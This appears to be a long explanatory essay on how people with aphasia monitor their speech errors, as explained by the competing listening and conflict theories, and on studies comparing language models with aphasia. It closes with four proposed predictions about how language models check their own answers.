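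### The errors CM noticed and the errors he missed

The case of CM, the man who relied on other people's reactions to tell whether he was making sense, supports the theory better. He too scored well above chance on tests of hearing and understanding words. Marshall and her colleagues asked him to say words and judge his own attempts. He was largely unaware of his errors when he named pictures, but when he repeated words he had just heard, he noticed many more errors and could detect his neologisms.

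In both tasks CM had to speak, hear his own voice and judge it. If his voice were not reaching his comprehension system, or if he were generally unable to speak and listen at once, he should have missed his errors in both. The tasks differed in how he arrived at the word. Naming a picture requires a speaker to get from a meaning to sounds, while repetition allows the speaker to copy the sounds and bypass the meaning. Marshall and her colleagues concluded that CM's monitoring broke down when he had to retrieve sounds from meaning.

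CM might instead have been checking by ear in both tasks, with a clear standard in only one. In repetition, the experimenter had just said the right word, so CM could have compared his attempt with his memory of it. When he named a picture, he had no recently heard word to compare with his own.

The researchers then tried to repair the link between meaning and sound. CM had six hours of therapy on 40 words. Most of the tasks were about meaning, such as picking out written words related to a target, and he spoke very little. If the therapy strengthened the link, he would be expected to name more pictures correctly and notice more of his remaining errors. To test this, the researchers showed him pictures of the 40 treated words and 40 untreated ones in random order. He named each picture and indicated whether he had got it right.

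His naming did not improve. He produced slightly fewer correct words than before, and did no better on treated words than on untreated ones. But his judgements were significantly more accurate, and he detected more of his neologisms. Almost all of this gain was on treated words, and he still missed neologisms for untreated words. If he had become more attentive, or readier to call any answer wrong, he should have improved on the untreated words too. The therapy seems to have changed something specific to the words he practised, although the evidence comes from one man and 40 words.

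Marshall and her colleagues think that the therapy strengthened the treated meanings enough to support monitoring but not enough to produce the words. Roelofs, in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, says the listening theory can also explain this result. If the meanings became stronger, CM had a better standard to compare with what he heard himself say. The case is good evidence that monitoring needs a clear target inside the speaker, but because both explanations fit, it doesn't settle whether the speaker compares that target with something heard.

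CM now knew more about his failures but spoke no better. Marshall notes that this could have distressed him, though it apparently did not.

### Close competition as a warning

John Laver proposed an early production-based theory in which each stage of speech production has its own monitor, which compares the stage's output with its target. Levelt objected that speakers have no conscious access to these stages and that the monitors would have no function other than inspecting them. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, accepts both objections and adds a third, that it is unclear why a stage that already has the right answer would fail to produce it.

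The conflict model, which Nozari developed with Dell and Schwartz, avoids the third objection because its monitor doesn't need the right answer. Nozari compares the monitor to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without knowing what a fire is. In the model, conflict between the two most active candidates plays the role of smoke.

Some patients seem to know that a word is wrong without knowing the right one. Nozari cites work by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz in which people with aphasia rejected a word without offering a replacement for 38% of errors of meaning and 8% of errors of sound. These rejections came faster than repairs. Another patient, trying to say "igloo", reached the word after several near misses and then kept trying to repair it. He was correcting himself without a clear idea of the target, which is hard to explain if correction depends on comparing each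 attempt with a known target.

Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, describe the network behind the model. It has three layers, for features of meaning, words and sounds. Naming a picture of a cat goes as follows:

1. The picture activates features such as FELINE, MEOWING and ANIMAL.
2. Activation spreads to the words linked to these features. *Cat* receives the most, but *dog* receives some because it is also linked to ANIMAL. Activation also spreads on to the sounds and back again.
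3. After eight time steps, the program selects the most active word. The monitor measures that word's lead over the runner-up.
4. The selected word gets a large boost. After eight more steps, the program selects the most active sound for each position in the syllable, and the monitor measures the leads among the sounds.
5. If conflict among the words or the sounds exceeds a set criterion, the monitor treats the response as an error.

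At each step, a node's new activation is (1 − *q*)*A* + Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + noise, where *A* is its current activation, *q* is the share that decays, *a*ᵢ is the activation of each node connected to it, and *w*ᵢ is the strength of that connection. Burgess and Nozari define conflict as ln(1/lead), so it rises as the lead shrinks, from about 0.7 at a lead of 0.5 to about 3 at a lead of 0.05.

Errors tend to come with small leads because random noise can easily overturn a small advantage but rarely a large one. When the network selects *dog* instead of *cat*, the lead is usually small. In 50,000 simulated trials of a later version of the network, average conflict was 2.6 standard deviations higher on errors than on correct words, so an undamaged system would have a very good warning signal.

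In this model, brain damage weakens the connections. Less activation gets through, but part of the noise stays the same size, so noise determines more of the selections. The invented leads below illustrate the effect on the error signal. Each speaker says four correct words and two wrong ones, and the monitor flags any word whose lead is below the cut-off.

| Speaker | Leads of correct words | Leads of wrong words | Cut-off | Errors caught | Correct words flagged |
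|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Damaged | 0.09, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.20 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Damaged | 0.09, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Damaged | 0.09, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The healthy speaker's cut-off separates correct words from errors perfectly. After the damage, every lead is small, and the same cut-off flags every word. Lowering it to 0.05 flags half of the errors and half of the correct words, and lowering it to 0.01 flags nothing. The correct word has the larger lead in only four of the eight possible pairs of a correct word and an error, so the AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

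Nozari explains why patients miss errors by assuming that speakers tolerate more conflict to avoid false alarms. But a patient with a different preference could have the same damage and reject nearly every word, which makes the theory hard to test on single cases. According to Marshall, GF, the jargon speaker who often commented on her failures, knew what words meant but couldn't get from their meanings to their sounds. On the conflict model, her signal for errors of sound should have been close to useless, so the theory can explain her awareness only if she tolerated unusually little conflict or caught the errors by ear.

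False alarms matter even in healthy speech, because most words are correct. Burgess and Nozari simulated a simple repair process in which the network selects a word, lets activation spread a little longer and switches if another word has become the most active. It repaired 76% of errors but also replaced 1.8% of correct words. The network got about 2% of words wrong, so in 10,000 words this process would fix roughly 150 errors and replace about 175 correct words. When the network switched only if conflict had also been high, it repaired 62% of errors and replaced 0.7% of correct words, or about 125 and 70 words respectively. This second version is more useful, and it is also realistic, since healthy speakers repair about 50% to 65% of their errors.

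The same simulations failed to reproduce one result. In an experiment, healthy people describing cartoons made more errors on the second object they mentioned than on the first, but also repaired a larger share of them. The basic model repaired a slightly smaller share on the second object, 59% against 62% on the first. Burgess and Nozari therefore added a loop that tracks conflict and strengthens the input where conflict has been high. People can evidently compensate when they expect difficulty, so being more prone to errors doesn't always mean being worse at detecting them.

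### The data from 29 patients

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz tested the model on 29 people with aphasia. They estimated the strength of each person's connections from meanings to words and from words to sounds. People with weaker meaning-to-word connections missed more of their meaning errors, and the same pattern held for word-to-sound connections and sound errors. Neither estimate predicted detection of the other kind of error. *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, 2011) reports a strong correlation between error detection and production skill, in contrast to the null result for comprehension. Later studies found the expected relationship for wrong words in 62 children and in 20 English-Spanish bilinguals speaking their second language.

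Roelofs objects that the patients may simply have heard their errors, whereas the conflict model is meant to explain how speakers catch errors internally. Nozari replies that listening could not have produced this pattern of results. A listener receives only the finished word, so if the patients were catching errors by ear, their success should have depended on how well they understood speech, not on the strength of one connection in production.

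The reply is convincing against a monitor that relies only on perceiving speech, but less convincing against Roelofs's version, which compares perceived speech with the concept and the word form that the speaker selected. Damage between meanings and words might disrupt the comparison with the concept but leave the comparison with the word form intact. Each kind of detection would then also depend on its own part of the production system. This explanation would need to be simulated and fitted to the patients to be persuasive, as Nozari, Dell and Schwartz did with their conflict account.

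Part of the remaining dispute is about labels. Nozari argues that Roelofs's model is no longer comprehension-based because it drops the deliberate listening that Levelt described. Roelofs replies in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that such a model is defined by its use of the comprehension system, whether or not the process is deliberate.

Nozari and Roelofs have a more substantial disagreement about what the brain stores. Comparing produced words with perceived words seems to require two sets of entries, and Nozari knows of no evidence for two sets at the level of words, though there is some at the level of sounds. With only one set, activation in Roelofs's model has to travel from a word to its sounds, across to the comprehension system and back to the same word. Nozari asks why it would take this detour when it can flow straight back from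 sounds to words within production. Roelofs had argued for a single listening mechanism because it was more economical, but on this point Nozari's account is the more economical one.

Nozari also disputes the evidence from the classic types of aphasia, because production is often more disordered in Wernicke's aphasia than in Broca's. Someone with Broca's aphasia might call a cat a "rat" or a "dog", while someone with Wernicke's aphasia might call it a "firple". Systematic studies have also found pronounced monitoring problems in Broca's aphasia, so the two types may differ less in awareness of errors than clinicians have assumed.

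The production theory implies different predictions for language models than the listening theory does, though again its proponents did not make them. While the model writes, the competition between candidate words should contain a sign of error, which a later check of only the finished text may miss. This sign should be least reliable on subjects where the model's answers are worst. It should also be absent for planted errors, because the model never chose those words.

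### Recovery and hesitation

If the same connections support speaking and monitoring, the two abilities should recover together. *Mechanisms of change in the evolution of jargon aphasia* (Eaton, Marshall and Pring, 2011) followed TK, who spoke in non-words and inappropriate words after a third stroke at 67. The researchers tested him eight times over 21 months on naming, reading aloud and repeating the same 40 nouns and 40 verbs. They counted him as aware of a failure if he declined to answer or tried to correct himself.

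TK got more words right in the last four rounds than in the first four, and he showed awareness of a larger share of his failures, mainly by trying to correct them. His accuracy and his signs of awareness were significantly correlated in five of the six tests. The production theory predicts this pattern, but two abilities that improve over the same months will correlate even if their causes are unrelated. TK also had meaning-based therapy throughout, and the repeated tests did not measure comprehension, so his comprehension may have improved too.

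The differences between tasks fit the theory less well. TK read words aloud about as accurately as he repeated them, and he did both much more accurately than naming. Yet he was better at noticing his errors in reading than in repetition, and no better in repetition than in naming. Eaton and colleagues suggest that the printed word gave him a lasting standard to check his answer against. If so, a target that stays available helps monitoring beyond any benefit from skill in production. TK also differed from CM, who noticed far more errors in repetition than in naming.

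Awareness of errors can apparently improve without production improving, too. Eaton and colleagues describe a man whom Green interviewed repeatedly over a year in the 1960s. His non-words gradually disappeared, but he replaced them with vague pronouns rather than the right words, using 18 in the first interview and 238 in the eleventh. He seems to have learned to avoid the words that gave him trouble. TK's picture descriptions hinted at the same pattern, with fewer non-words and more pauses and self-corrections over time, but also a narrower range of words.

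Pauses can show that a speaker is having difficulty producing speech even when the speaker doesn't mention it. An older theory held that jargon is produced because nothing inhibits it, which predicts that neologisms will occur in the middle of fluent stretches. Butterworth, in *Hesitation and the Production of Verbal Paraphasias and Neologisms in Jargon Aphasia*, tested this on a recorded interview with KC, a 72-year-old retired solicitor. He counted a word as hesitant if a silence of at least a quarter of a second came before it or before a small grammatical word attached to it.

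Of KC's 84 neologisms in noun position, 44 (52%) were hesitant, compared with 36 of his 165 real nouns (22%). Among words of all kinds, 71 of 150 neologisms and 186 of 1,793 other words were hesitant. A listener who flagged every hesitant word as a neologism would have caught 47% of the neologisms and wrongly flagged 10% of the other words, for an AUROC of about 0.68. Speakers also pause between clauses, but the difference remained when Butterworth left out the words that began a clause.

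Butterworth took the pauses as signs of a failed search for a word's sounds, and their lengths fit that reading. The longest pauses came before neologisms that resembled KC's other neologisms and no real word. Shorter pauses came before distortions of real words, as if the search had partly succeeded. KC sometimes corrected himself, and he restarted his sentences 17 times, a higher rate than in healthy speakers, but only three of these restarts were near a neologism.

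KC's production system thus showed some sign of trouble, but he seldom acted on it. The conflict model can explain his pauses, since close competition between words may delay selection, but it must also explain why he didn't reject what he then said. A search can be slow without the speaker detecting an error, and KC may never have registered that his had failed. He also seemed largely unable to understand speech, so the listening theory can explain his silence about the neologisms equally well. RMM's jargon came without such hesitations, so KC's pattern isn't universal.

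### Whether different errors need different monitors

The auditory agnosia patient corrected errors of sound but ignored errors of meaning, so one monitor may not handle both. Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, examined this in a larger group by recording left-hemisphere stroke survivors naming pictures. They counted an error as detected if the person commented on it or tried to correct it. The 64 people with enough errors to analyse detected 40% of their errors on average.

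Different abilities were related to detecting errors of sound and errors of meaning. People detected more sound errors if they spoke in longer utterances and had better executive control, which the researchers measured by how much worse people did when recalling a series of digits or block taps in reverse order. Detection of meaning errors was related only to how well people matched spoken words to pictures. That relationship (standardised coefficient 0.52) is about as strong as the one Dean and colleagues found between comprehension and self-correction.

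This result appears to support a listening monitor for meaning and a production monitor for sound, but Mandal and colleagues point out that matching words to pictures may depend on the same links between meanings and words that people use in naming, in which case the conflict model also predicts the result. However, overall naming accuracy was almost unrelated to the detection of either kind of error, with correlations of 0.08 for meaning and −0.06 for sound. This doesn't refute the conflict model, because a total naming score mixes several sources of failure, but it does mean that people who name better don't necessarily monitor better.

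The link between long utterances and the detection of sound errors is also hard to apply to jargon. Jargon speakers talk fluently and still miss their errors, so a lack of fluency can't explain their poor monitoring. People who say little may also comment less on their mistakes, whether or not they notice them.

The results also do not require two completely separate monitors. Among the 29 people who made enough errors of both kinds, those who detected more of one kind tended to detect more of the other (a correlation of 0.57). A shared process that uses different sources of information would explain this just as well as two monitors that the same stroke often damages together.

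The researchers also mapped the brain damage associated with poor error detection. For errors of sound, it was in the white matter of the left frontal lobe and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in executive control. The result held after they controlled for utterance length. Areas used for producing and controlling speech therefore matter for monitoring it, as production theories predict. For errors of meaning, they found no significant location, but with only 29 people they could easily have missed one.

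Brain imaging gives the conflict model more mixed support. Its proponents think the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects the conflict signal before a person speaks. In *Cerebellar and Cortical Correlates of Internal and External Speech Error Monitoring*, healthy speakers did a task that primes slips of the tongue. The cerebellum was more active when they were at greater risk of a slip but spoke correctly. The medial frontal and temporal cortex were more active when they made an error aloud. The frontal and temporal activity fits a response to spoken errors better than it fits the detection of conflict before speech.

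Riès, Xie and colleagues (2013), in *Role of the lateral prefrontal cortex in speech monitoring*, used electrical recordings to study a brain response that begins before speech and peaks within a tenth of a second of its onset, too early to depend on hearing the word. In 12 people with damage to the left or right lateral prefrontal cortex, this response was larger when they named a picture wrongly than when they named it correctly. In a task that required following an arbitrary rule about colours, the response did not differ between errors and correct answers. Activity over the temporal lobes also began before speech and was larger for naming errors, so the early signal is not confined to the frontal lobes.

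This can be reconciled with the map from Mandal and colleagues, in which damage to much the same region was associated with missed errors, because Riès and colleagues measured a response in the brain, while Mandal and colleagues counted what people said about their errors. Nozari cites evidence that this kind of response occurs even after errors people do not consciously notice, and Roelofs cites a review concluding that it tends to be larger after errors they do notice. If both are right, a patient's brain could still distinguish a wrong word from a right one even if the patient never tries to correct the error.

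## Arguments for and against comparing language models with aphasia

Both theories of monitoring explain how people check their speech, and much of the evidence for them comes from people with language impairments caused by a stroke. The most direct reason to apply the theories to language models would be that what happens inside a model resembles what happens inside an aphasic brain. One research group reports finding such a resemblance.

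Language models and people with Wernicke's aphasia both produce fluent language that is often wrong or makes little sense, and both sometimes repeat uninformative words. To find out whether this resemblance extends beyond behaviour, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues compared how patterns of activity change over time in brains and in models (*Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, 2025).

### Landscapes of brain and model activity

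The brain data came from two public collections of scans of people who lay in a scanner without a task. They covered 234 people with aphasia after a stroke, 15 with a stroke but no aphasia, and 63 with neither. The analysis of each person's scan had five steps:

1. The researchers averaged the activity in each of nine brain networks, such as the visual and auditory networks, and labelled each network active (+1) or inactive (−1) at each moment. Nine networks with two states each allow 2⁹, or 512, patterns.
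2. They gave every pattern an energy, *E* = −Σ*h*ᵢσᵢ − ½ΣΣ*J*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. Here σᵢ is the state of network *i*, *h*ᵢ is its tendency to be active, and *J*ᵢⱼ is the tendency of networks *i* and *j* to be in the same state. They fitted *h* and *J* so that a pattern's probability was proportional to *e*^(−*E*), which gives common patterns low energy and rare ones high energy.
3. They looked for patterns with less energy than all nine neighbours, meaning the patterns that differ in only one network. Each is the bottom of a valley in the energy landscape.
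4. They simulated a random walk of 100,000 steps across the landscape. At each step the program picked a neighbouring pattern at random. It always moved there if the energy was lower. If the energy was higher by an amount *d*, it moved with probability *e*^(−*d*), which is 37% for a rise of 1 and 5% for a rise of 3.
5. They measured how long the walk stayed in each valley (the dwelling time) and how often it passed from one valley to another (the transition frequency).

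In a University of Tokyo press release about the study, *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025), Watanabe compares the process to a ball on a curved surface. The ball comes to rest in a deep valley but rolls around among shallow ones.

The researchers summarised each set of dwelling times and transition frequencies with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a few values account for nearly all of the total. For dwelling times, the coefficient is 0 if a walk spends 25% of its time in each of four valleys, and 0.72 if it spends 97% in one valley and 1% in each of the others.

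The two coefficients separated the types of aphasia fairly well. In people with Broca's aphasia or anomic aphasia (a usually mild type that mainly affects word-finding), the walk divided its time more evenly among the valleys than in the controls, who had had a stroke but did not have aphasia. The researchers grouped conduction and Wernicke's aphasia as "receptive". In this group, dwelling times were about as uneven as in the controls, but transitions were much more uneven, so the walk used a few routes heavily and the rest rarely. The more uneven the transitions, the worse these people understood speech (a correlation of −0.53).

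The models were ALBERT from Google, GPT-2 from OpenAI, Llama-3.1 from Meta and LLM-jp-3, a Japanese model related to Llama. The researchers sorted each model's internal units into nine clusters, to match the nine brain networks, and repeated the analysis. In all four models, dwelling times and transitions were more uneven than in the controls and in people with Broca's or anomic aphasia. The models differed less clearly from people with receptive aphasia, and on a plot of the two coefficients they lay closest to the people with Wernicke's aphasia.

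Watanabe suggests in the press release that models may be stuck in "a kind of rigid internal pattern" and so use their knowledge less flexibly. This remains a guess, because Watanabe and colleagues did not measure how flexibly their models used knowledge. It fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose models often gave a right answer only after someone rephrased the question.

### Limits of the landscape evidence

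Only six of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia. The claim that the models resemble them rests partly on finding no significant difference, but a comparison with so few patients can miss a large one. The dwelling times of GPT-2 and the six patients did not differ significantly (*t* = 1.5). If each of the 200 texts that GPT-2 continued counts as one observation, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is hardly evidence that the two are the same.

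The other 46 people in the receptive group had conduction aphasia, the type best known for self-correction, so highly uneven transitions can't be a sign of unawareness. The match is also incomplete because the models differed clearly from the controls in dwelling time, while the people with conduction aphasia did not.

It is also unclear whether a model's activity after it has produced an answer is comparable to that of a resting brain, as Watanabe and colleagues assume. ALBERT doesn't write answers, so they fed its output back into it tens of thousands of times and analysed the resulting activity. They made Llama-3.1 continue for about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), past the points where it would normally have stopped. These conditions are very different from a chatbot answering a question. The models were also small, from 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network)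 for ALBERT to 13 billion for LLM-jp-3, and far less capable than the best models of 2026.

The only artificial networks in the study were language models, so the uneven transitions might be common in artificial networks of any kind and unrelated to fluent error. Linking them to errors would require showing that models with more uneven transitions make more mistakes, but the researchers did not score the models' answers. They also did not measure confidence or awareness of errors in patients or models, so the press release's headline about "overconfidence" goes beyond the data.

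Watanabe and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the headline does. "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage," Watanabe says in the press release. They acknowledge that their groups and models were small, and say that hallucinations and receptive aphasia may have different causes. Hallucinations seem to come from inaccurate knowledge acquired in training, whereas a stroke damages the brain's ability to match words and sentences appropriately. They also note that speech in Wernicke's aphasia tends to have poor cohesion, while GPT-4 can improve the cohesion of people's essays.

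The study is interesting as a way to classify types of aphasia from scans, but it is very weak evidence about self-checks because it compares neither errors nor their detection.

### Models damaged on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately damaged models to see whether something like aphasia results. Two early attempts, *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) and *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), disabled parts of models built from many specialised sub-networks and reported output that resembled Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. In the 2025 study, retraining the surviving parts restored some of the lost language.

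*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares a damaged model with individual patients. The researchers used LLaVA 1.6, which accepts pictures as well as text, and 175 pictures from a standard naming test. The intact model named 158 of them correctly. The researchers then added random noise to the weights (the strengths of the connections) in one of the model's 40 layers at a time, varying the share of the layer affected and the amount of noise. They ran each of the resulting 4,000 settings with 50 different random draws.

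The damaged model made most of the errors that patients make, such as calling peas "corn" and a tractor "sassd". For each of 278 people with aphasia, the researchers searched for the run whose mix of responses was closest to that person's. Allowing for how much a patient's score normally varies between two tests, the closest run matched on at least six of seven response categories for 97.8% of the people, and on all seven for 79.5%.

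These figures are less impressive than they sound because each patient was compared with 200,000 runs. When Yang and colleagues drew just five settings at random, 34.9% of the patients had a match on at least six categories. When they broke the links between categories, so that each count was realistic but the combinations were arbitrary, 25.8% still had one. The damaged model therefore reproduces something about how patients' errors occur together, but much of the headline result comes from searching so many runs.

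Some patients often replace a word with another real word that merely sounds like it, such as "pair" for "pear", but the model rarely did. These errors made up about 38% of responses from patients whose errors were mostly of this kind, but never averaged more than 8.4% in any layer of the model. Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not look up words by their sound. This limits the comparison, since much of the evidence about how patients monitor themselves concerns errors of sound.

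Roll, Kries and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). They set some or all of the weights in one component to zero in five models of about a billion parameters each, and collected 112,426 outputs. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored these outputs and 6,000 samples of human speech, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia, for the same symptoms. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs, signs of word-finding difficulty in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the outputs, and repetitive loops in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the outputs. In a smaller set scored by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 outputs from damaged models did.

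Some of this contrast has little to do with damage. The researchers made the models always choose the most likely next token, which encourages loops. Among longer answers, symptoms such as looping and drifting off topic were almost as common in intact models as in damaged ones (an average of 32.3% against 33.4%). The scoring is also rough. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, an earlier paper by Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), found only fair agreement among human experts on these symptoms (a weighted kappa of 0.286, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini agreed with the experts' consensus about as well, at 0.255. But the gap in word-finding difficulty is too large for rough scoring alone to explain.

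*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for damage to a model that produces a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and "model scrambles", the loops and stray symbols that only a machine would produce. They then disabled the model's attention heads, the small components that carry information from one part of a text to another, one at a time. They combined the most effective ones until the classifier recognised the target type, then restored any that turned out to be unnecessary.

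The method succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which combined seven models, two storytelling or instruction tasks and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. With 101 heads disabled, one Llama-2 model began its *Cinderella* with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." However, the type of aphasia did not carry over to other prompts, whereas a patient's Wernicke's aphasia is not confined to one task. On new tasks, the models damaged to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia gave only 1 answer of the intended type out of 184 scored, although the damage did impair their language generally.

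The same researchers had more success with undamaged models. They gave each model transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers, presented as its own output, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it generated text, a technique called steering, pushed its output towards the chosen type of aphasia. On new prompts, excluding scrambled answers, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 65% of answers steered towards Broca's aphasia and 63% of those steered towards Wernicke's. So intact models can imitate aphasic language, which is another reason not to infer a shared cause from similar output.

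These results can both be true, even though their conclusions seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues show that some form of damage can reproduce most patients' errors in naming pictures, while Roll and colleagues show that damage usually doesn't produce a human pattern in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues also explicitly limit their claim to matching outputs, not mechanisms.

### Whether anyone asked a damaged model to check itself

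None of these three experiments on damaged models tested whether the model could judge its own output. Yang and colleagues asked only for a one-word name. They counted both blank answers and explicit statements that the model couldn't name the picture as "no response", so their scores don't distinguish admitting a failure from saying nothing.

In the study that disabled attention heads, the researchers asked most models "Do you know the story of Cinderella?" and rejected any damage that made the model answer no. The Llama-2 model with 101 disabled heads answered that it knew the story but could not tell it. This is weak evidence of anosognosia, because the researchers had selected for that answer and the question was about knowing the story, not how well the model told it. They also asked the two questions in separate conversations, so the failed attempt was not in the model's context when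 it answered.

Roll and colleagues came closest to testing whether a damaged model can check for errors. They gave Gemma 3, one of the models they studied, 50 speech samples from people with aphasia and 50 from healthy speakers, and measured the probability it assigned to each. The intact model assigned higher probabilities to the healthy speech, and the difference was about as large after either of two kinds of damage. A damaged model can therefore still be sensitive to the difference between healthy and aphasic language. But the samples all came from people, and the same measure could fail on the model's own output, because a model that always writes its most probable token will tend to assign a high probability to its own jargon.

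The Text Aphasia Battery omits the questions about self-awareness that some clinical tests include, but it scores visible repairs such as false starts and repeated attempts at a word. Symptoms of disrupted fluency, including false starts, averaged 13.9% in the human samples and 1.4% in the damaged models. The intact models hardly showed such symptoms either, so the low rate in the damaged models is not evidence of unawareness.

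*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) applies the clinical term to a different question, whether a model can detect that it is running on compressed weights. This knowledge would be closer to a patient's general awareness of having had a stroke than to noticing a wrong word. No study has yet made the central comparison for this subject, between a damaged model's errors and its own judgments of those errors.

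### Differences that matter for checking

A person with aphasia has lost an ability and may not know it, whereas an ordinary model that invents a court case has lost nothing, so explanations such as psychological denial do not apply to it. Ordinary models also have some awareness of their limits. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, reports that leading models released since early 2024 show a limited but growing ability to assess their own confidence and act on it.

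Models also usually understand text well. PK, the jargon speaker who could not tell speech sounds apart, had an obvious obstacle to hearing his own errors, whereas a current chatbot can usually explain what is wrong with a garbled sentence. If it misses an error in its own answer, the likely cause is narrower than poor comprehension, such as lacking the relevant fact.

The dispute between Roelofs and Nozari about how planned words get from production to comprehension has no exact counterpart in language models, because the same weights read the question and write the answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads, exactly as written, before it chooses the next. Speech disappears once spoken, but a model can reread its whole answer word for word after finishing it. In this respect a model is more like RMM when she wrote, since she did monitor her writing, than when she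 spoke.

The most important difference is in the kind of error. A man who calls the Queen "tween" knows whom he means but fails to find the word. A monitor can compare the result with what he meant, and anyone listening can hear that something is wrong. The *Varghese* decision that ChatGPT cited did not exist, so a monitor had no correct target to compare with the answer, and nothing in the sound or grammar of the case name revealed the error.

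This contrast is weaker for the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues describe, in which a model has the knowledge but fails to use it. That is somewhat closer to failed word retrieval, so a comparison with aphasia is more promising for these errors than for pure inventions.

### A shared explanation without a shared cause

These differences rule out saying that a model "has" aphasia, but one explanation can apply to two systems that work in quite different ways. A carpenter who measures a board twice with a ruler that is a centimetre short will get the same wrong length both times. An accountant who converts a bill twice at an outdated exchange rate will get the same wrong total. The two errors have no physical cause in common, but both checks fail because they rely on whatever caused the error. This explanation also predicts that an independent ruler or an up-to-date rate would reveal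 the mistake.

Theories of self-monitoring explain unnoticed errors by relating the ability to produce language to the ability to recognise errors. That relation does not depend on neurons or a stroke, so the pattern of failures that each theory implies can carry over to language models.

A prediction drawn from the comparison must be tested on models, and its success would be little evidence about patients. It might also succeed for reasons unrelated to aphasia. Someone who knew nothing about aphasia could guess that a model will miss errors it doesn't know are errors, or that it will check badly on subjects where it answers badly. The comparison deserves more credit if it leads to less obvious predictions, such as that a model will miss errors only in its own text, or that its checking will improve while its answers stay as bad as before.

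### Four predictions

The researchers who studied the patients made none of the predictions below. All four are inferences from their findings and theories.

| Prediction for models | Inferred from | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checks fail where the model could not recognise the error in anyone's text | The listening theory and patients such as PK, who understood speech poorly | The model misses the same error whoever is said to have written it | The model recognises the error in other people's text but not in its own |
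| 2. Checks fail on the model's own text only | Patients who could recognise errors in other people's speech but missed their own | The model separates right from wrong answers better when they appear to be someone else's | The change of author makes no difference, or makes the model reject right and wrong answers alike |
| 3. Checks worsen as answering worsens | The production theory and the 29 patients whose weaker connections went with more missed errors | AUROC is lower on subjects where the model answers less accurately | AUROC does not follow accuracy |
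| 4. Checking can improve while answering does not | CM, who judged his words better after therapy but named no more pictures | Some treatment raises AUROC and leaves accuracy unchanged | Checking improves only when answering does |

The first two predictions conflict for any single error, because the model either can or cannot recognise it in someone else's text, but both can be right about different errors. For example, a model may fail to recognise an invented court case whoever seems to have written it, but might overlook an arithmetic mistake only when the mistake is its own.

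A test of the second prediction has to count false alarms. Suppose a model flags 20% of wrong answers (*d*) and 5% of correct ones (*f*) when they are labelled as its own, and 70% and 55% when they are labelled as someone else's. It catches more errors under the second label, but its AUROC, (1 + *d* − *f*) / 2, is 0.575 in both cases. The model has become harsher without getting better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The same may be true of the patient who recognised more errors in the examiner's recording than in his own, and we can't tell without knowing his false alarms on both recordings.

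The third prediction needs similar care, because approved answers become less reliable on hard subjects even if the check stays equally good. Suppose a check always catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct answers. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, about 2% of the approved ones will be wrong. If 40% are wrong, about 22% of the approved ones will be. Only a fall in AUROC, or a worse combination of detection and false alarms, would show that the check had deteriorated. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, cites evidence that better reasoning does not automatically bring better monitoring and can even work against it, which gives some reason to doubt a simple link between the two abilities.

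The fourth prediction requires answering and checking to be at least partly separable. An experiment in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) shows that they can be in an artificial system. When the experimenters removed the part of an agent that represented its own state, the agent's accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%, but its confidence became constant and so was a worse guide to which answers were right. However, they had built the agent with a separate component for representing its state, which an ordinary language model may not have.

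A strict production theory fits the fourth prediction poorly. It holds that the same connections support naming and checking, so strengthening them should improve both. The theory could still fit if checking needs less strengthening than naming, as Marshall and her colleagues proposed for CM. If models also resemble CM in improving mainly on what they have practised, training a model to check its answers on one subject should help much less on other subjects.

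## Whether models catch errors better in text presented as someone else's

An experimenter can test the first two predictions together by keeping an error the same and changing only who seems to have made it. A model that misses the error either way fits the first prediction, and one that misses it only when the text is presented as its own fits the second.

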